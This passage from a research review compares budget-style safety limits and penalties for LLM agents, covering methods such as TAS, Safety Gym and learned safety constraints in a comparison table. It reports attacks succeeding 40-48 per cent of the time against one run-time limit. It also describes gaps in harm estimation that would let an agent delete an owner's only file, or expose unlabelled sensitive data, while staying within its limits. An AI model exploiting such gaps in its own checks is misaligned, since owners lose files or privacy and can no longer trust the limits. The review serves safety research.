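For the two GPT models, a limit on the average was barely better than no limit. This supports the concern that an average can obscure rare, severe harms. But for the same action, the average of the worst outcomes is never lower than the ordinary average, so if both versions used the same budget, the limit on the ordinary average was looser. A smaller budget for the ordinary average might have reduced the difference in results.

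The system's limit also doesn't hold in every run. Between 40 and 48 per cent of these attacks succeeded against it. A harmful output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about an 82 per cent chance of not appearing among 200 samples. The extra sampling also takes a lot of computation, and the whole system needs about 2.3 times as much as an undefended agent.

### When the cost itself is a guess

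The Safety Gym simulator detects when a robot touches a hazard, but TAS has to estimate the harm from a tool call. It first assigns a risk level with a base cost of 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 units, then multiplies this by factors for things like personal data, outside recipients and irreversible actions. It also adjusts the result using a language model's judgement.

Counting only the rule-based part, reading an ordinary file counts as 0.4 units of harm (0.5 × 0.8) and deleting one counts as about 13 (6 × 2.2). A budget of 20 would allow one deletion but not a second. If the first file deleted was the owner's only copy, the owner would lose it even though the system stayed within the budget. Pan and colleagues chose the budget by testing several values for a good balance between safety and usefulness, but an owner cannot learn from those tests what one unit of harm means.

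Pan and colleagues also report low error rates for their risk evaluation, but these figures do not show how accurately the system estimates harm. The rate of missed risks, 3.93 per cent, equals the rate of successful attacks in another test, and the rate of false alarms, 36.68 per cent, equals the share of tasks the agent failed to complete in that test. An agent can fail a task for many reasons besides a false alarm.

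Another approach is to learn the limits from examples. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use examples of safe and unsafe text to fit several boundaries that enclose a safe region in a model's internal representations. The method steers the model back when its output would fall outside that region. They report fewer successful attacks with little loss of performance on standard tasks. The limit is explicit, but the labelled examples determine what it covers. If they never treat a client's name as sensitive, the model could expose one without crossing a boundary.

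Li and Shi show how much a slightly inaccurate cost can matter in training. On simulated customer-service tasks, they compared their fixed rules with a language model that judged its own actions. The judge flagged every violation, and 94 per cent of the actions it flagged were violations. Over three runs, agents trained with the fixed rules averaged 0.38 violations per episode and completed 33 per cent of tasks, while agents trained with the judge averaged 0.94 violations and completed no tasks. The spread in the completion rate suggests that one of the fixed-rule runs succeeded and two failed, so the advantage is less certain than the averages imply. But a judge that seems accurate on a fixed set of examples may be a poor basis for a penalty, and an explicit budget that uses the same judge would be subject to the same errors.

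### How far the results are comparable

The studies answer different questions, even where their conclusions sound opposed.

| Study or method | Main comparison | Fixed weights tried | What the limit covers | Source of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Budget or reward only | None | Average cost | Simulator |
| Roy and colleagues | Budget or fixed penalties | A grid | Average rate of violations | Simulator |
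| MC-CPO | Budget and blocking, or fixed penalties | One main setting and a sweep of five | Average discounted cost | Model of a student |
| RLVP | Penalties or outcome only | No sweep reported | No stated limit | Fixed rules |
| CARL | Extra reward or task reward only | Four above zero | No stated limit | Change in the model's output |
| TAS | Run-time budget or other defences | None | Estimated worst outcomes | Rules and a language model |

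Only Roy and colleagues search thoroughly for good penalties and then compare them with limits on the same behaviour. Their result favours limits because they are more convenient, and it covers only simulated game characters. None of these experiments settles whether a budget would work better than a well-tuned penalty for language-model agents.

There is no evidence that any of the trained agents stays within a limit in every run, and testing alone could not provide it. Even after 1,000 runs without a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An owner who needs stronger assurance has to rely on a mechanism such as a shield or a spending cut-off, and on the accuracy of the model or price list it uses.

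No study in the table tests all three risks that Su and colleagues name. TravelPlanner includes a spending limit, and TerminalBench includes destructive commands. TAS comes closest, but it counts exposure of personal data and irreversible actions toward a single limit, so an agent that has exposed nothing can delete more before reaching it. A test of all three risks would need a separate limit for each. An experimenter can count dollars and lost files in a single run, but would have to repeat the task many times with different secrets to measure what the agent's choices reveal.
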